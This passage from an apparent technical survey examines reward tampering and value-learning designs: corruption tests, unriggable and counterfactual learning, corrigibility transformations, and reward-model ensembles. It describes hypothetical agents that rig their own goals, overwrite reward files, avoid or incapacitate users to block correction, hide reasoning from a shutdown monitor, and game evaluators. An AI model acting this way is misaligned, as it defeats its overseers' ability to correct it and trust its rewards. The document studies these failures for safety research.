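Σ_x ξ(x|π) · Σ_R ( Σ_d ξ(d|x,π) · ξ̂(R|now,d) ) · R(x) = Σ_x ξ(x|π) · Σ_R ξ̂(R|now) · R(x).

Two policies that pass and differ only in the data they produce therefore have the same value, so the agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data.

The stricter condition can also exclude honest learning. Suppose the chess agent might see a notice announcing that the loser takes the prize. Once it has seen the notice, it expects honest rewards to convince the learner of u₂, so the expected belief in u₂ is close to 1 instead of 1/3. Any policy under which the agent might see the notice and then lose honestly therefore fails the condition. The condition suits worlds in which observations reveal nothing about future data, but such worlds are rare.

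### When the world model knows the answer first

The corruption test's main flaw is the same one that separate components caused in the one-step model. A world model that already includes the ordinary rules of chess predicts that a single honest loss will raise the learner's belief in u₁ from 2/3 to 1, so losing honestly fails the test.

The remedy Everitt and Hutter mention replaces the current belief on the left side of the test with the belief the agent would expect under a default policy π₀. The table shows both versions of the test, averaged over futures, applied to five plans. The default policy is to lose one game with a working sensor.

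| Plan | Expected belief in u₁ | Compared with current belief (2/3) | Compared with default policy (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose with a working sensor | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Never lose | 2/3 | Passes | Fails |
| Lose with a device that shows −1 at random, two-thirds of the time | 2/3 | Passes | Fails |
| Lose with the sensor jammed at 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Lose with the sensor jammed at −1 | 1 | Fails | Passes |

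The original test wrongly forbids the first plan, the honest loss, and wrongly permits the third, the random device. The repaired test corrects both errors, but it also requires the agent to learn whatever it would have learned under the default policy. A plan that wins every game therefore fails, while a sensor jammed at −1 passes because the agent happens to learn the same thing from it as it would under the default policy.

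How well the repair works depends heavily on the default policy. If the default were to do nothing, the learner would expect to stay at 2/3, and the repaired test would be as bad as the original. Everitt and Hutter say only that the repair can improve the situation somewhat. They also doubt that separate components with a corruption test are clearly easier to build than an integrated Bayesian reward predictor.

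### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A designer can ask for a learning process that has the same expected result under every policy, instead of comparing each policy with one default. Armstrong and colleagues study what this requires. They describe a learning process by a rule P(R|h), which gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. They then define two properties.

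A process is uninfluenceable if the true reward function depends only on the environment μ, meaning the fixed facts about how the world responds to each action. The agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) · ξ(μ|h).

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the result on average. Let E(h) be the expected reward function after a complete history h, which is the average of all the reward functions weighted by P(R|h). Formally, unriggable means that, from any point in the history, the average of E(h) over the possible endings is the same for every policy.

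The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker earns 10 under the banker reward function R_B, and being a doctor earns 1 under R_D, so the child would rather hear "banker". The learning rule is always the same. Only the child's beliefs about the parents differ:

| What the child believes | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Type of process |
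|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and each answer is equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

In the first case, there is a fact about the family's view, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. In the last case, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

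The second case looks like the first on average, but it contains no fact for the child to discover. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes R_B certain, so R_B must be the true reward function there. By the same reasoning, asking the father makes R_D the true one, which contradicts the first conclusion.

The example also shows that unriggability is fragile. If a child in the second case overhears how each parent would answer and learns that they disagree, the child moves to the third case and can rig the result. The definition must hold at every point in the history, so a process in which this might happen was never unriggable. The corruption test fails for much the same reason, because in both cases the agent can predict what it would learn before the learning takes place.

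An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that gives less reward than another under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother in the third case reduces the reward by 1, whatever the child's goal. The child still asks her, expecting 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would bring only 1. Yet asking her gives less reward than asking the father under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty like this, and that any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if its reward functions are suitably relabeled.

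### The many-step version of an unchanged posterior

Unriggability carries the idea of Lemma 13 over to many steps. Since the expected reward function at the end is the same under every policy, it is meaningful after an incomplete history too. Call it E(h) there as well. Now let the agent take any action a. It will see some observation o and continue from there, so the average over endings splits into one part for each observation:

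E(h) = Σ_o ξ(o|h,a) · E(hao).

The expected reward function is a martingale, meaning that its average value after the next observation equals its current value. The child in the second case starts with an even mixture of R_B and R_D and ends up with either one with equal probability, so the average stays the same.

Only the reward function stays the same on average. The agent can still raise the amount of reward it expects to earn by acting well, which is the purpose of the design.

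The martingale condition is weaker than Lemma 13 in two ways. It holds on average over observations rather than separately in every state, and it fixes only the expected reward function rather than the probability of each candidate. For example, an agent certain that its goal is an even mixture of R_B and R_D has the same expected reward function as an agent that gives each a probability of one half.

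The chess coin toss, in which the agent can swap its two possible goals but not the colours, illustrates the first weakness. The expected reward function is half "white wins" and half "black wins" whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still gain by reversing its goal completely. Suppose it wins 60% of the games it tries to win and can lose 99% of the games it tries to lose, with no draws. Its expected reward is 0.6 without the swap. If it swaps, its expected reward by the new goal rises to 0.99, and it wins 1% of its games.

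### What Theorem 4 preserves

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, Theorem 4, which seems at first to rule out such reversals. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. Agents using the two processes also predict the same observations. The proof constructs the uninfluenceable process by enlarging the set of environments to include every deterministic one, then attaching a suitable reward function to each.

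For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction gives:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | True reward function in the rebuilt process |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D |
| Banker | Doctor | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| Doctor | Banker | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| Doctor | Doctor | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B |

If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and their reward functions average to R_B, so the child acts exactly as before. But no row contains R_B, so the rebuilt child is learning about a different set of goals. One of them gives banking one and a half times its original reward and penalises being a doctor.

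The theorem preserves only expectations. An agent's value for a policy depends only on the expected reward function, so its best policy stays the same, including any bad behaviour that policy produces.

In the original coin toss story, the coin lands the same way whether or not the agent swaps the goals. In the construction's enlarged set, "how the coin lands if I swap" and "how the coin lands if I don't" are two independent facts. The agent only ever sees one of them, so its predictions don't change. The rebuilt agent still swaps its goals and loses on purpose, but this now counts mathematically as learning a fact about the world. A designer who wants to prevent the reversal has to check which facts the goal depends on, which the equations for the expected reward function don't show.

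The paper's appendix describes a way to make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action, but this can produce goals that nobody proposed. In one example with candidate rewards R and R′, one action always makes R the goal, and another makes the goal either R or R′ with equal probability, depending on an observation. If the first action is the default, the correction changes the second action's two possible goals to 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′. Their average is R, as required, but under the first of these goals the agent may spend the rest of its time working against R′.

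### Learning from what would have happened

A safer construction bases the goal on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a sealed envelope:

- If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal.
- If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own goal.
- If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it again cannot influence its goal. It can still write in the envelope, but doing so reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

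To apply this to any learning process, the designer fixes a default policy π. In each environment, the true reward function is the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed π:

P(R|μ) = Σ_h P(h|π,μ) · P(R|h).

This depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition. In the coin example, with "don't swap" as the default, heads always means the agent should win with white, so the swap becomes useless.

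Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can do this without a Bayesian learner, as long as it can predict what data it would have received under the default policy. However, the agent can no longer ask for the information it needs. It learns something relevant only if the default policy would have come across it, so they suggest a default policy that explores at random or actively seeks knowledge. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore a real correction from the user if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

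### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a four-by-three grid. From the agent's starting square, the money is one square north, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent treats the two reward functions as equally likely until it has asked a parent.

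A standard agent used the learning rule directly. A counterfactual agent used "walk to the mother" as its default policy, so its goal was whatever the mother would say. The experimenters trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and took the mother's answer as the truth when they scored the results:

| What the parents will say | Type of process | True reward, standard agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
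|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Unriggable but influenceable | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother and back, because its goal becomes R_B only once she has answered.

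In the second row, the standard agent avoids both parents because either would say "doctor", which would leave it with a goal worth little. It keeps an even mixture of the two goals, takes the money, and values the trip at 4.9, although the trip is worth −0.1 under the doctor reward function. The cake-or-death agent likewise refuses to ask its programmer, but this agent learned to refuse by trial and error.

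The third row matters most for the agreement condition because this process satisfies the martingale property. The standard agent asks the father, who is closer, and estimates that it earns 5.2 on average. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its true average is therefore 2.45, the mean of 5.2 and −0.3.

This result depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were the true one, the standard agent would earn its 5.2, and the counterfactual agent would fall to half of 5.0 plus half of −0.5, or 2.25. So the third row is better evidence that the agent ignores whose answer counts than that counterfactual learning is superior. The first two rows don't have this problem, because a pointless walk is a waste under either reward function, and in the second row the parents agree.

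The experiments are tiny, and the designers gave the agents the correct beliefs about the parents from the start. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback that is hard to see in a small grid. An uninfluenceable process requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

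### Designs that need no agreement

Other designs avoid having to match two sets of beliefs. The simplest uses a stationary reward function, which scores every plan by the agent's current beliefs, regardless of any data the plan would produce. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt future data, as long as it ignores that its goal will change.

If the agent takes future changes to its goal into account, it has a reason to prevent them, because they are a loss by the standard of its present goal. It may therefore try to stop the learner from receiving data, for instance by incapacitating the people who send it.

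Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the settings directly. The paper works out what an optimal agent of each type would do:

| Design | Behaviour |
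|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Changes the settings to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Stationary, takes future changes of goal into account | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Stationary, ignores future changes of goal | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers what the user wants |
| Counterfactual | Works out what the user would have set, and gathers diamonds |

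The stationary agent that ignores changes behaves well here, but it has other weaknesses. Like the sandwich drone, it assigns no value to finding out what its goal is, and it doesn't expect to be corrected. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, the agent's world model predicts that people object to stealing, but its reward learner has not learned this. The agent carries out its plan to steal anyway and stops only after people notice and send new data. It can also get stuck if an action accidentally corrupts the data so that repeating the action seems best, in which case it may repeat the action forever.

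Opryshko and colleagues propose a practical method related to the stationary design. Their agent rejects any experience that would make it behave worse, as judged by its current estimate of value. They prove that if this estimate is always within ε of the true value, the agent never accepts an update that lowers true performance by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that raises it by more than 2ε. The guarantee applies to one update at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

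In seven environments, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. One was a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. The agent learned to reject experiences that would have led it to push rocks. It would have had the same reason to reject them if the user had sincerely changed their mind about rocks. Protecting an agent's current values from tampering therefore also prevents users from correcting them, unless the designer provides another way to change them.

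### Direct learning

In direct learning, the agent's goal is the intended reward function, and the agent uses the user's data only as evidence about that function. One example is the integrated Bayesian reward predictor, which has no second set of beliefs to match.

Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has only one reason to influence the user's data, which is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This rests on three assumptions:

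- The data affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- The intended reward function reveals nothing about how the world works.
- The rewards themselves do not depend on the data.

The assumptions are easy to break. For example, a user who publishes their feedback breaks the first, because other people may react to it. Even when all three hold, an agent seeking better information can cause harm. The paper mentions, as an example, an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

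The larger difficulty is specifying the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of data given the intended reward function. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience within the model, and the designer has to supply it. The usual assumption that users act more or less rationally fails for data the agent has tampered with, so the designer again needs a corruption model, which is what made B hard to derive from C. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

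As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its goal directly but ignores the possibility that someone will change how it learns. It then has no reason to resist such a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the learning rule with one that always returns the current reward function.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a separate limit, using an assistant that helps a person whose goal it has to learn. In its experiments, the person chooses among five products, and the person and the assistant each have information the other lacks. The assistant can hide a product's details, which can steer the person away from a product it knows to be bad but also destroys information that only the person had. An assistant with no private information had no incentive to interfere, and the incentive grew as its private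 information increased. So an agent can share a person's goal and still have reason to control what that person sees, which may affect the feedback it learns from.

### Accepting updates without seeking them

A more recent proposal addresses the incentive to block learning. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts updates. The construction has three steps:

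1. Give the agent a free option to refuse any update, so that it never pays to prevent one by other means.
2. Reward each action, as soon as the agent chooses it, with the value the original goal would predict if the agent refused all updates.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates, and make the agent care only about this immediate reward.

Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target and risk a shutdown request on the way, or first press a button that disables such requests. Under its original goal, walking straight and refusing requests is worth 10, pressing the button first is worth 9, and walking straight and accepting requests is worth 6. After the transformation, walking straight and accepting requests is worth 10 plus the bonus, so it becomes the best choice.

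Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates and does not reduce its performance before the first update request. The theorem covers goals that do not include their own preservation as an end in itself. In grid worlds, agents trained the standard way resisted updates, while agents trained with the transformed goal accepted them. Describing the transformed goal in a prompt also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

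This method removes the reason a stationary value learner would have to silence its users, but it does not give the agent a reason to consult them. The agent scores each action as though no update will change its goal, and it receives the bonus for accepting updates, not for obtaining them. The method also relies on a designated channel for updates, and the agent will accept any false updates that someone else manages to send through it.

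Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that only predicts, and whose training depends entirely on a fixed dataset and a prior. The effects of its predictions on the world never feed back into its training, so training does not favour predictions that bring about convenient data. The researchers prove that, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

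This resembles uninfluenceable learning, except that the predictor has no reward function to learn. It also excludes the kind of evidence a value learner depends on, because the chess agent learns about u* from a judge who responds to the agent's moves.

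## What present-day reward models can supply

Developers of language models do not normally write down a reward predictor B or a utility prior C, but they do have reward models, which learn from people's judgements to score a model's answers. In this setting, a state s consists of a prompt, the answer, and the condition of the system that grades it. Reward models could supply a rough C for such states, but they are a poor source of B, because B has to predict the reward the model actually receives, even when the grader is broken.

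The closest thing to B in current practice is the critic, a network that some training algorithms use to estimate the average reward for a prompt (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*). A critic gives one number per prompt, but the consistency test needs a probability for every possible reward for a particular answer. The designer would therefore have to train a separate predictor on a log of the rewards the model received.

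### From one score to a utility prior

A single reward model gives each answer one score. Used as a utility prior, it puts probability 1 on one utility function, so the agent has nothing left to learn about utility. An honest answer passes the test only if the predictor gives that same score probability 1.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers train for the same job, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Each member is a complete candidate utility function. If the designer gives K members equal weight, the implied reward distribution is

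C(r|s) = (number of members that give s the score r) / K.

An ensemble of reward models is already a crude prior over utility functions. Because every member scores every answer, the ensemble also specifies how the rewards of different answers vary together, which predictions for single states do not.

A Bayesian reward model replaces the short list with a continuous range of functions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with a simple version of this idea. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum θᵀz. The weights θ start with a bell-shaped prior around zero. After training, they have an approximately bell-shaped posterior around the best-fitting weights θ*, with covariance H⁻¹, so the score of an answer has

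mean θ*ᵀz and standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The designer could read C(r|s) off this bell curve, but its width is only approximate. To save computation, the method omits from H a factor of at most 1/4 for each comparison. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the standard deviation at most half what it should be. *RewardUQ* sets its confidence bounds at 2 standard deviations for one type of ensemble and at 0.5 for the Bayesian model. Such bounds can show which answers are more uncertain, but the consistency test requires actual probabilities.

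A value learner must also update its prior as it observes rewards. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to this. Its model treats the reward as a hidden random variable and infers a posterior over it from a few demonstrations.

### Three reward models and a predictor

Suppose a language model writes notes on chess games. Human graders send it a reward of −1, 0 or 1 through a file, and a separate predictor forecasts the reward that arrives. The designer builds C from three equally weighted reward models. The last column gives the total variation distance between B and C. The figures are invented.

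| Note | Scores from the three models | C: probability of −1, 0, 1 | B: probability of −1, 0, 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Wrong, and overwrites the file with a 1 | −1, −1, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Correct but unusual | 1, 0, −1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Wrong, but convinces everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

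With a tolerance of 0.05, the test correctly permits the first note and rejects the one that overwrites the file. It also rejects the unusual note, because the reward models disagree about it while the human graders mostly agree. The last note passes with a perfect match, but B and C are both wrong about it, and the comparison doesn't show their error.

The example depends on the reward coming from people, but developers often use the ensemble's average score instead. The first note would then always receive 2/3, and a good predictor would learn to expect that. But no member of the ensemble gives the note 2/3, so C assigns this reward a probability of zero and the note fails. The same would happen to any honest answer on which the members disagree. The designer could instead pick one member at random before training and let it grade everything. B and C would then agree at the start, and the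 agent could learn which member is grading it, but its "true" utility function would be a reward model's and not a person's.

The designer also cannot save effort by computing B from the ensemble, because B would then equal C even for an answer that overwrites the file.

### Scores without a common zero

In the usual model of comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x is

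σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Because only the difference between two answers' scores affects the prediction, a reward model can shift its scores by a different amount for each prompt without changing its predictions. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes an ensemble's disagreement hard to interpret. For example, three reward models might give two answers the scores (2, 1), (12, 11) and (−3, −4). All three predict that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time, so no comparison between the two answers can tell the models apart. Yet their scores for the first answer have a standard deviation of 7.6, and C would treat them as three very different estimates of its value.

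*RewardUQ* addresses this with a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards opposite values, such as 0.5 and −0.5. This makes the members comparable, but it also places the midpoint of every pair near zero. Two excellent answers to one prompt therefore get similar scores to two terrible answers to another, so the scores still don't measure an answer's absolute quality.

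For the test to work, the ensemble members' predictions and the received reward need the same zero and unit. They also need a common set of grades, because scores of 0.71 and 0.72 for the same answer count as different rewards unless they are rounded to the same grade. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale each judge's scores using data kept separate from the final evaluation. They warn that this doesn't automatically remove differences between judges that vary from prompt to prompt.

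Two kinds of data could supply the missing level. One is direct ratings of individual answers, which Xu and colleagues say would make the problem well defined but are scarcer than comparisons. The other is comparisons between stretches of behaviour of different lengths, which Van Roy (2025) describes in *Reward Learning*. If people judge a stretch by its total reward, adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the total for a five-step stretch by 5 and for a three-step stretch by 3. The shift no longer cancels, so in principle such comparisons can determine the zero point. However, Van Roy gives reasons to doubt that people judge by the total.

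The designer might instead apply the test to score differences, subtracting the score of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt from every score. Tampering that raised one answer's reward could still fail this test, but tampering that raised all rewards for a prompt equally would pass. That is harmless if the agent only chooses among answers to that prompt, but not if it can influence which prompts it receives. This version of the test is a suggestion, not a published method.

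### Does uncertainty rise in the right places?

To expose tampering, C should be uncertain about answers unlike those in its training data. Xu and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts the difference in reward between two answers, which avoids the problem of the missing zero. The model also measures how far a pair of answers lies from its training data. They trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. Its uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on the dataset it was trained on, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose.

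The researchers then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model to be judged again. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge responses correctly despite misleading style, the original model was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% to the stronger model raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 77.1%. The stronger model alone scored 88.1%. The uncertainty estimates therefore helped identify errors, although they missed many.

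Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, report an even closer link between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. They inferred a posterior over linear reward functions from pairs of texts, one from a language model trained to avoid toxic language and one from the same model before that training. The variance of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the algebra, because the variance in a linear model is itself a kind of squared distance in feature space. The result shows that the variance can be used to identify unusual texts, which is useful, but not that it can be used to identify texts the model has scored wrongly.

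Models in an ensemble can also score ordinary answers differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for a factual answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may be the harmless kind that Xu and colleagues describe, since comparisons would not have fixed the zero point of each model's scores.

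Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless show that a variance estimate can be useful. In a simulated choice among three answers, a policy that ignored the variance of its reward estimates did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took the variance into account. The simulation assumes that each estimate is right on average and that errors in different estimates are independent, so it leaves out the case where every model gives its highest score to the same bad answer.

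There is less evidence about answers that a model has learned to exploit. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model, varying how strongly the first stage of training held each to its starting behaviour. They then rewarded each version with the scores of three reward models. Average disagreement among the reward models was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 in the three versions, and the paper's measure of damage from reward gaming was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. Both rose together, but from the second version to the third the damage more than tripled while disagreement rose by 3%, so a threshold on disagreement would hardly have separated those two versions. The study also has very few conditions, and the paper's interpretation of a negative gap between proxy and true reward, that the proxy was too high, is the opposite of what its own definition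 implies.

*RewardUQ* found that no method was best throughout, and that performance depended more on the model's size and what it had previously been trained for than on the choice of method. Larger models tended to be more overconfident. The predicted preferences were reasonably well calibrated, but the test requires calibrated reward levels. The study also did not use any of the models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which would test them harder because it searches for high scores.

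### Errors that every model shares

The disagreement in an ensemble shows only the errors that its members do not share. Afrin and Shihab make this precise. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, adding judges makes the variance of their average error as small as the designer likes, but if the errors have correlation ρ, it never falls below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single judge's error. In one audit, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

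Their Proposition 4 is more damaging for the agreement condition. For any set of scores, adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves both the scores and the disagreement between judges unchanged. Three judges who all give a chess note a 1 might be right about a good note or wrong about a bad one. No calculation on their scores can distinguish these cases without outside evidence or further assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reached a similar result about faulty sensors.

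Adding members to an ensemble does not help with this kind of error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce, so any bias in that average carries over to the trained model.

Shared errors appear to be common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures them directly, though in language models answering multiple-choice questions rather than in reward models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

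However, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A utility prior keeps the minority predictions that a vote discards, so a trusted reward could later raise the probability of the one member that was right. But Bayes' rule in Everitt and Hutter's form eliminates a candidate after a single mismatch. If a reward model were right 90.5% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would have a 5% chance of surviving 30 trusted rewards. An ensemble of imperfect models therefore needs a rule that gives each candidate some probability of being wrong about any one answer.

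Judges can also share an error because they learned from people under the same wrong assumption. Van Roy recalls an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which people compared short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder. People had presumably preferred clips that approached the key, and the reward model treated the approach as valuable in itself. Every member of an ensemble that learned from those comparisons in the same way would probably make this mistake. Even a small error of this kind can be enough to trap the agent. In Van Roy's version of the three-state example, the agent stays in the intermediate state forever if that state is credited with a twentieth of the goal's reward.

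Ensembles still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems and used different sets of judges to pick the best. Five judges together picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overestimated the quality of their choices less. But choosing by their average score gave a correct solution on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had one among the 32. None of the other methods tested for combining the scores was clearly better than averaging.

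### Two cases of reward gaming

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that gamed four evaluators at once. The researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how strongly the evaluators answered "Yes" when they judged its solutions. Three evaluators were separate language models that did not change during training, and the fourth was the model itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

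A mismatch test would probably have missed this if the designer had built C from the same four evaluators. Their reward arrived unaltered, but their judgments were wrong, a case the one-step model leaves out. A prior based on the correct answers would have exposed the problem, because B would have predicted a high reward for solutions to which C gave a low one. But a designer who can check every answer could use those checks as the reward. The test would be useful only if checking some problems produced a prior that was also reliable on problems nobody can check.

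In the second case, Bou and colleagues updated their posterior in five rounds and used its average after each round as the reward for training a language model. The model trained on the first-round reward gamed it, avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original toxicity classifier, without these side effects.

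A mismatch test might have caught part of the problem here. The model with the first-round reward was also more toxic than the later ones, so a predictor trained on the original classifier's scores should have scored some of that model's texts differently from the first-round posterior. The predictor would not have penalized a nontoxic text for being incoherent, because the classifier does not measure coherence.

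Neither model altered the reward after the judge gave it. The self-grading models in Africa and Ting's experiment come closer to doing so. A predictor would soon have learned to predict high grades for poor summaries, while a prior based on the outside measure of quality would not have predicted them. The test is best suited to this kind of case, provided that C comes from a source the model cannot influence.

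### No test on a large model

A limited search found only one test of the agreement condition, Everitt and Hutter's own experiment with 20 states, and none on a large model. The studies of reward models measure uncertainty, accuracy and the effects of training, which are relevant to whether a usable C is possible, but they do not compare C with a separate forecast of the reward received.

A first experiment could use mathematics problems with known answers. The designer would build C from an ensemble whose scores share a common scale, and train B on logged rewards, including some from a deliberately broken grader. The designer would then measure the share of honest answers that pass, the share of tampered answers that fail, and how often B and C agree on a wrong answer.

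The last of these may take a lot of data to measure. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of checked answers to try to put a guaranteed limit on their ensembles' error on mathematics problems, but the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Outside mathematics, the checks themselves are in doubt. Two judges kept out of the ensembles as outside standards had a rank correlation with each other of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
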